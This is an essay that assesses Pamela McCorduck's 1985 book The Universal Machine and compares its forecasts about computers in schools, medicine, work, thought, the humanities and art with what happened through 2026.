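# Pamela McCorduck's The Universal Machine (1985) and its forecasts of computing's impact

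## What is The Universal Machine, and what does it claim?

Pamela McCorduck's *The Universal Machine* (1985), subtitled *Confessions of a Technological Optimist*, is a book of connected essays on how computers were affecting people's lives in the mid-1980s and what they might do next. McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence (AI), used "technological optimist" to mean someone who expects computers, on balance, to enlarge human abilities. McGraw-Hill published the 305-page book in September 1985, and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich followed with a paperback in 1986.

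The essays range from sport to art to public policy. Kirkus Reviews (1985) picked out a chapter on children learning to use computers in Senegal, a discussion of computers in medicine, and a visit to a camp where adults went to get over their fear of computers. McCorduck mixes this reporting with memories of her childhood and asides on earlier and later chapters. For most of the changes she expects, she gives a direction but no date.

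### The author and the moment

McCorduck came to computing from literature. She took a degree in English at Berkeley in 1960, then helped two professors there, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, with *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early book on AI. When Feigenbaum moved to Stanford in 1965, she went with him as his assistant. AI was then small and slightly disreputable. Bolter (1984) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence* that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and his colleagues were misfits in the world of computing in the mid-1960s. Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them.

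In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck describes an afternoon at Stanford in 1965 that changed how she saw the subject. She was showing round a Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, who wanted to try Doctor, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. When the program asked about his family, Yershov began to type out his worries about his wife and children, though he knew that no person was at the other end. McCorduck and a group of graduate students stood behind him, painfully embarrassed. She published the story more than fifty years later and may remember it as neater than it was. It still illustrates the central idea of the 1985 book, because a machine had led a man to behave as he otherwise would not have.

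She later taught in the English department at Carnegie Mellon University, where she came to know Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two more of AI's founders. She interviewed researchers for *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field for general readers, and then wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with Feigenbaum. She was not trained in the field, but by 1985 her friendships with the people building the technology had given her unusual access and good reason to think well of them.

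Much of the hope of those years rested on expert systems, which were programs that applied rules and facts from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosis. An engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate component, the inference engine, compared the rules with the facts of a case, added any conclusions to those facts, and repeated the process until it reached an answer or had to ask the user for more information. The program could explain its reasoning by listing the rules it had applied. Expert systems were attractive because a hospital or firm could copy a scarce skill as cheaply as any other software. But the interviews were slow and expensive, and a program with hundreds of rules about one subject was useless for any other.

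Japan turned this research into a matter of national rivalry. In 1982, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry and electronics firms began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for AI. Engineers had named earlier generations of computers after their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to ever denser chips. The fifth was named for a new purpose, drawing logical inferences, which its machines would do with many processors working at once. Feigenbaum and McCorduck urged Americans to take the challenge seriously and scolded the country's intellectuals for ignoring it. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, they wrote that most of these intellectuals lived in "a dream world, irresponsible and whimsical". The reviewer noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies selling AI software, and doubted that the Japanese would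 fully succeed.

The doubt was justified. By the time the project wound down in the first half of the 1990s, its researchers had built working parallel computers. But commercial machines had become so fast and cheap that few buyers wanted specialized ones, and no new industry grew out of the Japanese designs.

In 1984, Bolter described AI as "more respectable, though still controversial". The magazine Computers and People (1985) listed thirty of the more than sixty presentations at an AI conference in Long Beach, California, in spring 1985. Personal computers were also arriving in homes and offices. *Becoming the Universal Machine* (Morrison, 2004), a study of how 1980s culture imagined the computer, uses two dates as markers: August 1981, when IBM's entry into the market made personal computers respectable in business, and January 1983, when *Time* named the personal computer "Machine of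 the Year" in place of a person. McCorduck was writing for readers who had just bought a computer or were wondering whether they should.

### Why "universal machine"

The title comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In the popular history *Tools for Thought*, Howard Rheingold (1985) recounts that Turing, then a young Cambridge don, finished a paper on mathematical logic in 1936 that he expected perhaps a dozen people to understand. In it he imagined a very simple device with a long tape running through it, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol. The device reads one square at a time and follows a fixed table of rules. For a given state and symbol, each rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Each table defines a machine for one job, such as adding numbers or sorting a list.

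Turing then noticed that a table of rules is itself only a string of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. He showed how to build one particular machine, call it *U*, that reads the description of any other machine *M* along with some input *x*, and then does, step by step, what *M* would have done with *x*:

*U*(description of *M*, *x*) = *M*(*x*)

This is the universal machine, which *Tools for Thought* describes as capable of "simulating the actions of any other machine". The description of *M* is what people now call a program, and changing it makes the same device do a different job. "Universal" here refers only to computation, and Turing proved in the same paper that some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any machine of this kind. Real computers also have limited time and memory, while the imaginary machine does not.

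The title *The Universal Machine* suits a book about one device used in medicine, schools, studios and government. A computer can be put to work in a new trade by changing its program, whereas an engineer would have to rebuild a loom or a printing press. The publisher's summary of a later popular history with the same main title, *The Universal Machine From the Dawn of Computing to Digital Consciousness* (2012), opens with the same contrast between computers and other inventions, and lists writing, composing music and designing buildings among the computer's uses.

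But the mathematics explains only why computers *could* spread so widely, and for decades they mostly did not. Morrison describes a habit of "one machine for one use" that lasted well into the age of large corporate computers. SABRE, a big networked system for airline reservations, handled only bookings and tickets, and most people depended on a small group of specialists to use such machines. Around 1980, computers became cheaper and easier to get access to. Even then, somebody had to write each program, and universality in Turing's sense was not much help in fields where specialists could not put their skill into rules, a problem the makers of expert systems kept running into.

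### The comparison with printing

According to Kirkus Reviews, the book's thesis is that the computer is to the twentieth century what the printing press was to the fifteenth. It has changed how people think and act, often subtly, and the changes matter more for their combined effect than for any single dramatic event. McCorduck called the computer "a vehicle for inducing a change in behavior", which is a stronger claim than that computers save time. For example, a writer who swaps a typewriter for a word processor at first does the old job faster. Soon the writer revises more, because a revision no longer means retyping the page. Over some years, editors gradually come to expect clean copy and late changes, without anyone deciding on the change.

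*Tools for Thought* draws a parallel with the fifteenth century similar to McCorduck's. RAND's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* argues that the printing era is the best historical guide to the present one, because the press played a part in the Reformation, the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution. It is hard to determine how large that part was. The Renaissance was well under way in Italy before Gutenberg printed anything, so the press could have spread and strengthened it but could not have started it. It is similarly hard to tell whether computers have started a change in society or strengthened one already under way.

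If the comparison with printing is a good one, computers should have changed how people behave in many unconnected parts of life, including people who never chose to use one, much as printing affected people who could not read. The effects should also have grown after the novelty wore off. For about thirty years, printers mostly produced the same classical and religious books that scribes had copied, in the same style. Scientific illustrations, and secular books in local languages for a mass market, began to appear only around the mid-1480s. Computers should likewise go through a long period of imitating older technology before people put them to uses that the older technology could not have served.

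Evidence that computers mainly sped up what people already did would weaken the comparison with printing, as would evidence that the large changes had other causes, such as cheap long-distance telephone calls, and would have happened anyway. The comparison could also understate the computer's impact. A press copies text for people to read, whereas a computer carries out instructions, and if computers come to do much of the reasoning too, printing is the wrong precedent.

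Timing makes the comparison between computing and printing harder to judge. Engineers had large electronic computers running by the mid-1940s, and Gutenberg finished his Bible around 1455. Counting from those dates, McCorduck was writing at the equivalent of the mid-1490s, two decades before Luther's quarrel with Rome. The end of 2026 corresponds to the mid-1530s, when the Reformation had split the western church but the Scientific Revolution had hardly begun. By that measure, much of the evidence is available, but not all of it. The danger is that a defender of the comparison can always say that more time is needed.

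The comparison with the printing press also does not show that the changes are good. Presses printed pamphlets of religious war as readily as anatomy books, so an optimist needs a separate argument that the gains outweigh the harm.

### What could prove her wrong

Much of what McCorduck wrote was reporting on 1985, which can be checked. For example, Kirkus Reviews describes the Senegal chapter as an account of teaching computer skills to children in a country where few adults could read and reliable electricity was rare. *Computers and Literacy in Senegal* (Sylla, 1985), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers an exploratory study of elementary school children in Dakar, the capital, so the work with children certainly took place. However, accurate reporting on 1985 doesn't count as successful forecasting.

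Other passages express hopes that depend on what people choose to do. The Los Angeles Times, in its 1986 notice of *The Universal Machine*, quotes McCorduck's suggestion that the two superpowers could perhaps use computers to "model together". She does not predict that they will. If Washington and Moscow had refused, we would have learned something about the two governments but very little about computers. One can ask whether anything like this happened, but it would be odd to call the hope wrong if nobody acted on it.

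Value judgements are even harder to test against events. McCorduck wanted to redefine the humanities as structures for grasping the natural world and for expressing "our deepest longings", a definition that would include much of science and computing. Readers may find it generous or merely convenient, but nothing that happened between 1985 and 2026 could refute it, because it is a proposal about what people ought to count as the humanities.

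The remaining forecasts are directional ones, which give the direction of a change but not its size or date. The printing thesis becomes one when a reader extends it past 1985 to predict that computers will keep changing how people think and act, and that the changes will add up. This prediction could have failed, for example if computers had stayed in offices and laboratories or had been a fad like citizens' band radio. But because it gives no date or amount, even a small change in the right direction counts as a success. It therefore matters more whether computers caused the change and whether a sensible person in 1985 could have expected anything else. The second test is hard for McCorduck to pass, because Morrison found that very different 1980s accounts of the personal computer, both gloomy and cheerful, shared an "unchallenged assumption" that it would permanently change culture. A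 forecast that most of its readers already believed earns little credit for coming true. McCorduck deserves more credit where she went against the opinion of her day, or specified who would behave differently and how.

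## What did the book expect of computers in schools, medicine and work, and what happened?

### Schools

The Senegal classes that McCorduck describes grew out of a plan made in Paris. In 1981 the journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber persuaded President François Mitterrand to back a center that would use microcomputers to help poor countries develop. The Centre Mondial Informatique et Ressources Humaines opened in March 1982. Seymour Papert, a professor of mathematics and education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was its chief scientist, and Nicholas Negroponte, also of MIT, was its executive director.

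Euchner (1983) reported in *Seymour Papert's 'Microworld'* that the center's researchers expected microcomputers to soon cost as little as a portable television and respond to spoken commands. They thought people who could not read would then be able to get the information they needed to learn to read and support themselves, and that whole countries could skip stages of development. The center started pilot projects in Marseille and Dakar. It trained local volunteers in everything from programming to repairs so that they could introduce computers to the rest of the community. The center planned to extend the work from the cities to small towns and finally to traditional villages.

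Schools near Dakar received Apple II computers with Logo, a programming language for children that Papert had developed with colleagues. A child types commands that move a triangular cursor, the "turtle", which draws a line as it goes. To draw a square, the child tells the turtle to move forward and turn right 90 degrees, four times. The child can name that list of commands and use it as a single command in a longer program. Papert believed children could learn about angles, curves and large numbers this way well before schools usually taught them.

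Logo could teach grammar too. *History of Logo* (Solomon, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) describes a class of twelve-year-olds who wrote a program to build random sentences from lists of words. Some had mixed up their lists, and the program printed strings like "geese fat worms geese jumping". The children saw at once what was wrong and sorted the nouns from the verbs. Several of Logo's creators wrote this history, so they had reason to remember its successes. But the story is a concrete example of what McCorduck meant by a tool that changes behavior, since the program gave the children a new use for grammar.

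The center itself soon failed. According to Euchner, Servan-Schreiber's tight control irritated officials from Kuwait, India, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines who had shown an interest. Critics attacked the researchers for accepting a gift of American equipment, and the pressure to buy French equipment persisted. Papert resigned in November 1982, and Negroponte left too. By May 1983 Papert was saying that the project moved at a snail's pace. A new French government later closed the center.

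These quarrels were about control and money, so they are little evidence of whether the children learned anything. The research that might have answered that question was small. Sylla's MIT thesis reports two exploratory studies, and Papert, whose ideas were being tested, supervised it.

Even so, people were still citing the Dakar pilot long afterwards. In 2005 Negroponte launched One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit that set out to sell cheap, rugged laptops to governments for primary school children. OLPC News' *OLPC History* quotes the organization's account of Dakar, which said that poor and rural children "take to computers as easily and naturally as children anywhere". OLPC News accepted that the children had taken to the machines, but pointed out that the Dakar project had still failed. Enthusiasm for a computer is also weak evidence of learning, and Papert himself compared the attraction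 to that of Pac-Man.

Ames (2018), in *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation*, traces the trouble to Papert's theory of learning. Papert wrote that children learn programming "spontaneously", and that computers would help schools to wither away. Ames objects that learning is social, and that much of it depends on parents and teachers connecting new ideas to what a child already understands. Papert did this himself when he sat with children and steered them toward ideas he thought important, such as recursion, but he credited the computer with the results. If Ames is right, a visitor who saw delighted children and a row of Apple IIs in a Logo class could easily make the same mistake and overlook the role of the gifted adult, whom no government can supply in large numbers.

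Solomon and colleagues give the best reply, describing Logo as an environment with seven parts, of which the computer and the language are only two. The others include a collection of projects, a shared way of talking about them, and "a rich learning culture". They would expect "very limited educational benefits" from teaching programming without the rest. This answers the charge that Logo's creators had no place for other people, but it also means they concede most of Ames's practical point. Their account makes Logo hard to test, since a defender can blame any failure on a missing part, though it does imply that handing out computers with little else should achieve little.

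Peru tested that implication on a large scale. Cristia and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied more than 300 rural primary schools, some chosen at random to receive laptops from One Laptop per Child. The program raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil. After fifteen months, the researchers found no effect on mathematics or language scores, though pupils did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. *Laptops in the Long Run*, a follow-up by several of the same economists, used ten years of school records. Pupils in the laptop schools were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university. They became better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

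*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a more recent trial, this time with teachers guiding the sessions. Secondary school students in Nigeria practiced English after school with a chatbot built on GPT-4. After six weeks, the students chosen at random to take part scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of study, because the comparison group had no sessions of its own. The chatbot also taught a set subject, which is close to the structured computer lesson that Papert called "a bad thing".

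McCorduck was right that children in a poor country could learn to use computers, which was less obvious in 1985 than it is now. The larger hope was that computers would change how they learned. So far, that hope has come closest to being fulfilled where adults organized the learning around the computer.

### Medicine

On medicine, McCorduck mostly raised questions rather than making forecasts. According to Kirkus Reviews, she described computers speeding up medical analyses, then asked how far a computer should replace the tradition of consulting fellow doctors and how much extra cost the achievements of AI can justify. Both questions presuppose that a program could be worth consulting, which was far from settled when she wrote.

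The most ambitious attempt was INTERNIST-1, an expert system that Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Myers wrote in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that they built it because internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know, and because busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis when the disease was unusual.

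INTERNIST-1 worked from profiles of more than 500 diseases, instead of the if-then rules that many expert systems used. Each profile listed the findings that could occur with the disease, along with two numbers. One rated how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the other how often patients with the disease had the finding. A third number rated how important it was to explain the finding at all, whatever the disease. The program turned these ratings into points and gave every candidate disease a score:

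score = findings explained + links to diagnoses already made − expected findings that are absent − findings left unexplained

In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, a history of chronic alcoholism added 10 points if present and subtracted 15 if absent. The program then compared the leading disease only with diseases that accounted for much the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, the program accepted it as a diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained, and started again on the rest, so it could find several diseases in one patient. If the lead was smaller, the program requested more information.

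*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the INTERNIST-1 program on difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 1969. In these case reports, an invited expert discusses a patient from Massachusetts General Hospital before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was already in the program's knowledge base. Those 19 cases contained 43 diagnoses for the program to find.

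| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong and definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong but tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, against 65% for the hospital's clinicians and 81% for the discussants. It also settled on fewer wrong diagnoses than either group of doctors. This was a remarkable result for a method that added up points, but the selection of cases helped. A real patient may have a disease that is not in the knowledge base, which Miller and colleagues estimated covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

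INTERNIST-1 had no way to represent time, so it listed a symptom from last year together with one from this morning. It also could not reason about anatomy. In one case it mistook an inflamed pancreas for a liver tumor because it could not tell which organ was pressing on the stomach. Its most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong disease. The program was also laborious to use. In the sample consultation that Miller and colleagues printed, the user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, all in the program's own vocabulary, before it asked its first question.

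Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) that rule-based systems became less predictable as they grew, because each new rule could interact with the old ones in ways its author had not foreseen. Rule-based programs did well at finding faults in telephone lines, but that task is narrow and a missed fault does little harm, while a missed diagnosis can kill the patient. Newer programs that reasoned about causes could handle more complicated illnesses and explain their conclusions, but they were too slow to be practical, and few programs of any kind were advising doctors.

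Schwartz predicted in 1970 that computers would greatly extend the physician's intellect by 2000. After more than half that time had passed, he and his colleagues still thought a range of helpful programs possible by 2000, though not much sooner. This forecast was riskier than anything McCorduck is known to have said about medicine, because it had a date. In 2000, programs that could advise on a wide range of difficult diagnoses were still rare in ordinary practice.

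The assumption behind McCorduck's dilemmas now looks much stronger. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

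The Microsoft test, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), was harder than the 1982 test in an important respect. INTERNIST-1 started with a long list of findings from the published case, whereas the doctor or program in the Microsoft test had to work through each case in steps, choosing what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. The test also added up what these choices would cost.

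MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays five doctors in turn. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the favored diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the reasoning for consistency. In one case, a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and loose teeth. The language model GPT-5, working without the five roles, concentrated on nerve disorders and ordered one test after another. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach surgery and a diet with almost no fruit, and asked for a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

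How much this bears on the first dilemma depends on who the doctors were. The Stack reported in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* that the 21 generalists in the 2025 version of the test worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines and got about 20% right. Microsoft has since allowed reference materials, but the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle such cases in a real hospital. The study shows that the system beats a generalist working alone with a search engine. McCorduck asked about replacing a doctor's colleagues, and the 1982 test, though flawed, came closer to that question because it used the diagnoses of a leading hospital's own staff.

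McCorduck's second dilemma was what extra cost would be justified, but Microsoft estimates that MAI-DxO cuts the cost of diagnosis to between a half and a third of that of existing systems, mainly by avoiding unnecessary tests. That estimate comes from a simulation and leaves out what a hospital would pay to install and supervise the system. EconoTimes also noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where both dilemmas can be tested.

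### Work

McCorduck's visit to the camp for adults afraid of computers implies an expectation that ordinary adults would need computers and could learn to use them. This happened fairly quickly. Census Bureau surveys found that about a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, and more than half did by 2003. The book deserves only modest credit for this forecast, since few readers in 1985 would have doubted it.

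Whether computers made work lighter is less clear. Zocalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* argues that computers were supposed to reduce office labor but increased it. This would fit McCorduck's view that a tool changes what people do as well as how fast they do it.

AI has so far sped up coding much more than it has increased the amount of finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted did double, and the share that the firm later undid was no higher than before. But developers who know that their employer is counting changes can split one large change into two small ones. Another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that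 translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what is worth building, check it and persuade others to use it.

The camp also treats fear of computers as a lack of confidence that practice can cure. Others had a more practical fear. Papert told Euchner about unemployed young people in a Paris training program who were angry at computers for putting people out of work, yet were eager to use them. Learning Logo might have cured them of a phobia, but it would not have addressed their complaint about lost jobs.

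Kirkus Reviews does not mention who might lose work to the computer in its survey of the book's subjects. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* had already discussed the issue, counting 18 million clerical workers in the United States at the end of 1979, 80% of them women. The Department of Labor still expected 4.8 million new clerical jobs by 1990, including more typists and secretaries, which would make clerical work the fastest-growing occupation of the decade.

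The department was looking only about ten years ahead. Over the longer run, secretarial jobs were among those that computers most clearly reduced. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* starts from a map of the most common job in each American state in 1978 and finds that automation, with some help from globalization, has since reshaped all of those jobs except truck driving. Much of the typing and filing passed to managers and professionals, who now do it on their own computers. This gave managers a new ability, but it took work away from the women who had been paid to do it.

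## What did the book expect of computers in the arts, thought and politics, and what happened?

### Thought

According to the cover of *The Universal Machine*, the computer "liberates and magnifies" human intelligence. The phrase is marketing copy, but it suits a technological optimist. It could mean that people achieve more while using a computer, or that using one improves their thinking even after they switch it off. A pocket calculator easily helps people achieve more, but few teachers would say that it makes them think better without it.

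The first reading still fitted research well in September 2025. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been using GPT-5 on a problem in quantum computing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he recalls several rounds of seeing that the model's answer was wrong, telling it why, and getting a better one. He thought AI could help you "get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing". Someone without his training could not have told that the first answer was wrong.

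A result from November 2026 is harder to describe as magnification. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. The task is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a group, given the price of each possible cable between them. An algorithm has to look at every cable at least once, so its running time can at best be proportional to the number of cables.

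Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved that on average in 1995 with a randomized algorithm. It picks about half the cables at random and finds the cheapest network among them. It then discards any cable that would be the most expensive link in a loop formed with that network, since the final answer never needs it. Few cables survive, and the algorithm repeats the process on those. According to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, if the algorithm always kept a fixed half, an adversary could arrange the prices so that it kept all the bad cables. The notes list finding an equally fast method without randomness as an open problem. Chazelle had come very close in 2000, with a running time that exceeded the ideal by a factor too small to matter in practice. The new algorithm removes that factor, so its importance is theoretical.

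Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the authors described their paper's main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra. They said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. In Aaronson's 2025 example, the result depended on what the expert already knew, but here the experts supplied a famous question and tidied up the answer. "Magnifies" adequately describes their tidying but poorly describes the inventive step, which the model took for them.

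In an earlier release, in October 2026, OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems, after trying a model on about 4,000. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain systems of equations it is extremely hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of them, although some assignment satisfies 99%. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that she spent weeks working out what the proof meant, with help from colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and then gave talks to explain it. She could imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, as the book's cover had promised. But that autumn the ideas came from the AI, and her job was to explain them. Such work hardly sounds liberating, and Aaronson feared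 it could be "thankless, barely-credited, competitive, and unfun".

A defender of the cover could say that people still ask the questions. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009, and AI proved it seventeen years later, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). People also wrote the mathematics the models learned from. This is a good argument that humanity knows more because of computers, but a weaker one about any one person's intelligence. People may even lose the job of checking proofs. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge got from Anthropic models runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and nobody is going to read all of it.

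Testing the second reading, that people themselves think better, requires measuring what they can do without the machine. Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who could use a standard GPT-4 chatbot while practicing mathematics had practice scores 48% higher than those of students without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A third group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. Its practice scores were 127% higher than those of the group without AI, and its exam scores were about the same. The experiment covered only a few class sessions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

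Adults show a similar pattern. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people in the Boston area to write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine, or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers also recorded weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, but this is harder to interpret because less brain activity may simply mean that the task was easier.

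In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers use a code library that was new to them, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code. The sample was small, and the quiz did not measure what they would remember a month later.

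The best evidence for the second reading comes from the board game Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players may have memorized some of the better moves, but they also tried more new ones. They studied the machine's play but had to compete without a computer's help, whereas the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot had little reason to prepare to work alone. Computers can improve people's thinking, but the improvement depends on practice that a convenient tool makes easy to skip.

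### The humanities

McCorduck believed that if computers could improve thinking, the people who study human thought should have welcomed them. The Los Angeles Times reported that she spent a good part of the book attacking "pessimism and paranoia" in the humanities. Her complaint goes back to a lecture she heard the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow give at Berkeley in 1960. Snow argued that intellectual life had split into two cultures, with literary intellectuals and scientists no longer understanding each other. McCorduck called the literary side the First Culture.

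McCorduck's journals, printed in her memoir, record what she heard while working on the book. In September 1984 the chairman of Columbia's English department told her over lunch that computers might be useful but that his colleagues were hostile, some of them expecting "another passing fad". He mainly wanted advice about word processing, because his doctoral students were at a disadvantage without it. The following April a distinguished editor asked her whether expert systems would replace only people who had never been real experts. She answered that no firm would pay to build such a system except to replace an expensive expert. In her journal she attributed the question to prejudice, though it was a reasonable question about programs that failed outside a narrow subject.

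Her charge was also too broad. At a Columbia party in 1979, she had met professors of French, history and philosophy who were eager to hear what AI might do to their fields. Some humanists had been using computers for decades. Roberto Busa, a Jesuit priest, began an index to the works of Thomas Aquinas with IBM's help in 1949. In the first issue of the journal *Computers and the Humanities*, in 1966, Louis Milic complained that scholars still treated the computer as "a myriad of clerks or assistants in one convenient console" (reprinted in New Savanna, 2020). Milic was a humanist himself and, like McCorduck, wanted humanists to use the computer to ask new questions.

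In the book McCorduck asks a professor of classics, "Why the glory that was Greece?" He tries to think of some other lasting contribution, then settles on "written language". The answer suits her because, if the Greeks owed their glory to a technique for storing and passing on words, the humanities had rested on information technology from the start, and scholars could hardly dismiss the computer as mere engineering. It also fits her wish to redefine the humanities to include science and computing.

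The professor's answer leaves out much of the history. Egyptians and Mesopotamians wrote for more than two thousand years before Homer, and the Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians. An earlier Greek script, Linear B, survives almost entirely in palace records of goods such as sheep and oil. Writing made it possible to preserve the tragedies and Plato, but people had to find those uses for it, and most literate societies found others. If the computer resembles writing in this way, humanists have a good reason to get involved early. That is a better argument for McCorduck's case than the achievements of Greece.

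By 2019, according to McCorduck, nearly all the major American and European universities had formal programs in digital humanities, the use of computing to study texts, images and other records of culture. *Towards a purpose and a direction* (2021), a keynote for the European Association for Digital Humanities, describes a field whose research had grown beyond the speaker's ability to assess it.

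The work of Niek Veldhuis, a scholar of ancient Mesopotamia whom McCorduck visited at Berkeley, shows what the change meant in practice. Sumerian has no known relatives, so scholars work out its words by comparing them with Akkadian, a Semitic language in use at the same time. One project to write a Sumerian dictionary had produced four volumes in 25 years and reached the beginning of the letter B. Veldhuis instead puts words from scanned clay tablets online with glossaries, so that other scholars can interpret them without waiting for a finished dictionary. His group also uses names from contracts and inheritance documents to map who dealt with whom, which would be hard to do with paper cards.

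The growth of the digital humanities supports McCorduck's view of where scholarship was heading, but it did not end the doubts she called pessimism. *Debates in the Digital Humanities* devotes a part to criticism of the field, including chapters on why it was so white and how it had failed the novelist Don DeLillo. These critics use computers themselves, so ignorance of computers doesn't explain their doubts. McCorduck's redefinition of the humanities has caught on less than the tools have. Scholars mostly apply the new methods to the old subjects, and they still disagree about what the humanities are. Liu (2025), in *Humanities Definitions Research Project*, used an AI agent to work on the definitions.

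In the autumn of 2026, people outside the universities began solving ciphers that had defeated historians. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) that Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Historians still have to find out who wrote a deciphered text, whether the writer was telling the truth and what the reader did next. Even so, McCorduck's lunch companion at Columbia would have had difficulty dismissing as a fad a general-purpose program that let an engineer read a source specialists could not.

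### The arts

Kirkus Reviews describes none of the book's examples from art, and neither Kirkus nor the Los Angeles Times mentions AARON, the best-known drawing program of the day. McCorduck knew AARON, having gone to its 1983 show at the Brooklyn Museum and bought some drawings. In September 1986, a year after the book came out, she agreed to write about the program's creator, the British painter Harold Cohen. The result was *Aaron's Code* (1990), her detailed account of computer art.

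Cohen had represented Britain at the Venice Biennale before he took up programming in California. According to Boing Boing's *How an AI drawing program shook the art world in the 1970s* (2023), his program AARON was meant to find the minimum conditions under which a set of marks works as an image. He wrote down what he knew about drawing as rules, for example that a near object hides part of a far one and that small things near the top of a picture look distant. The program chose where to start, what to add and when to stop. It had no camera, so it kept an internal record of the whole drawing and checked it before making each mark. Some choices were random, so no two drawings were the same, and nobody could interfere once a drawing had begun. At first Cohen colored the drawings by hand, and AARON did not choose its own colors until the late 1990s.

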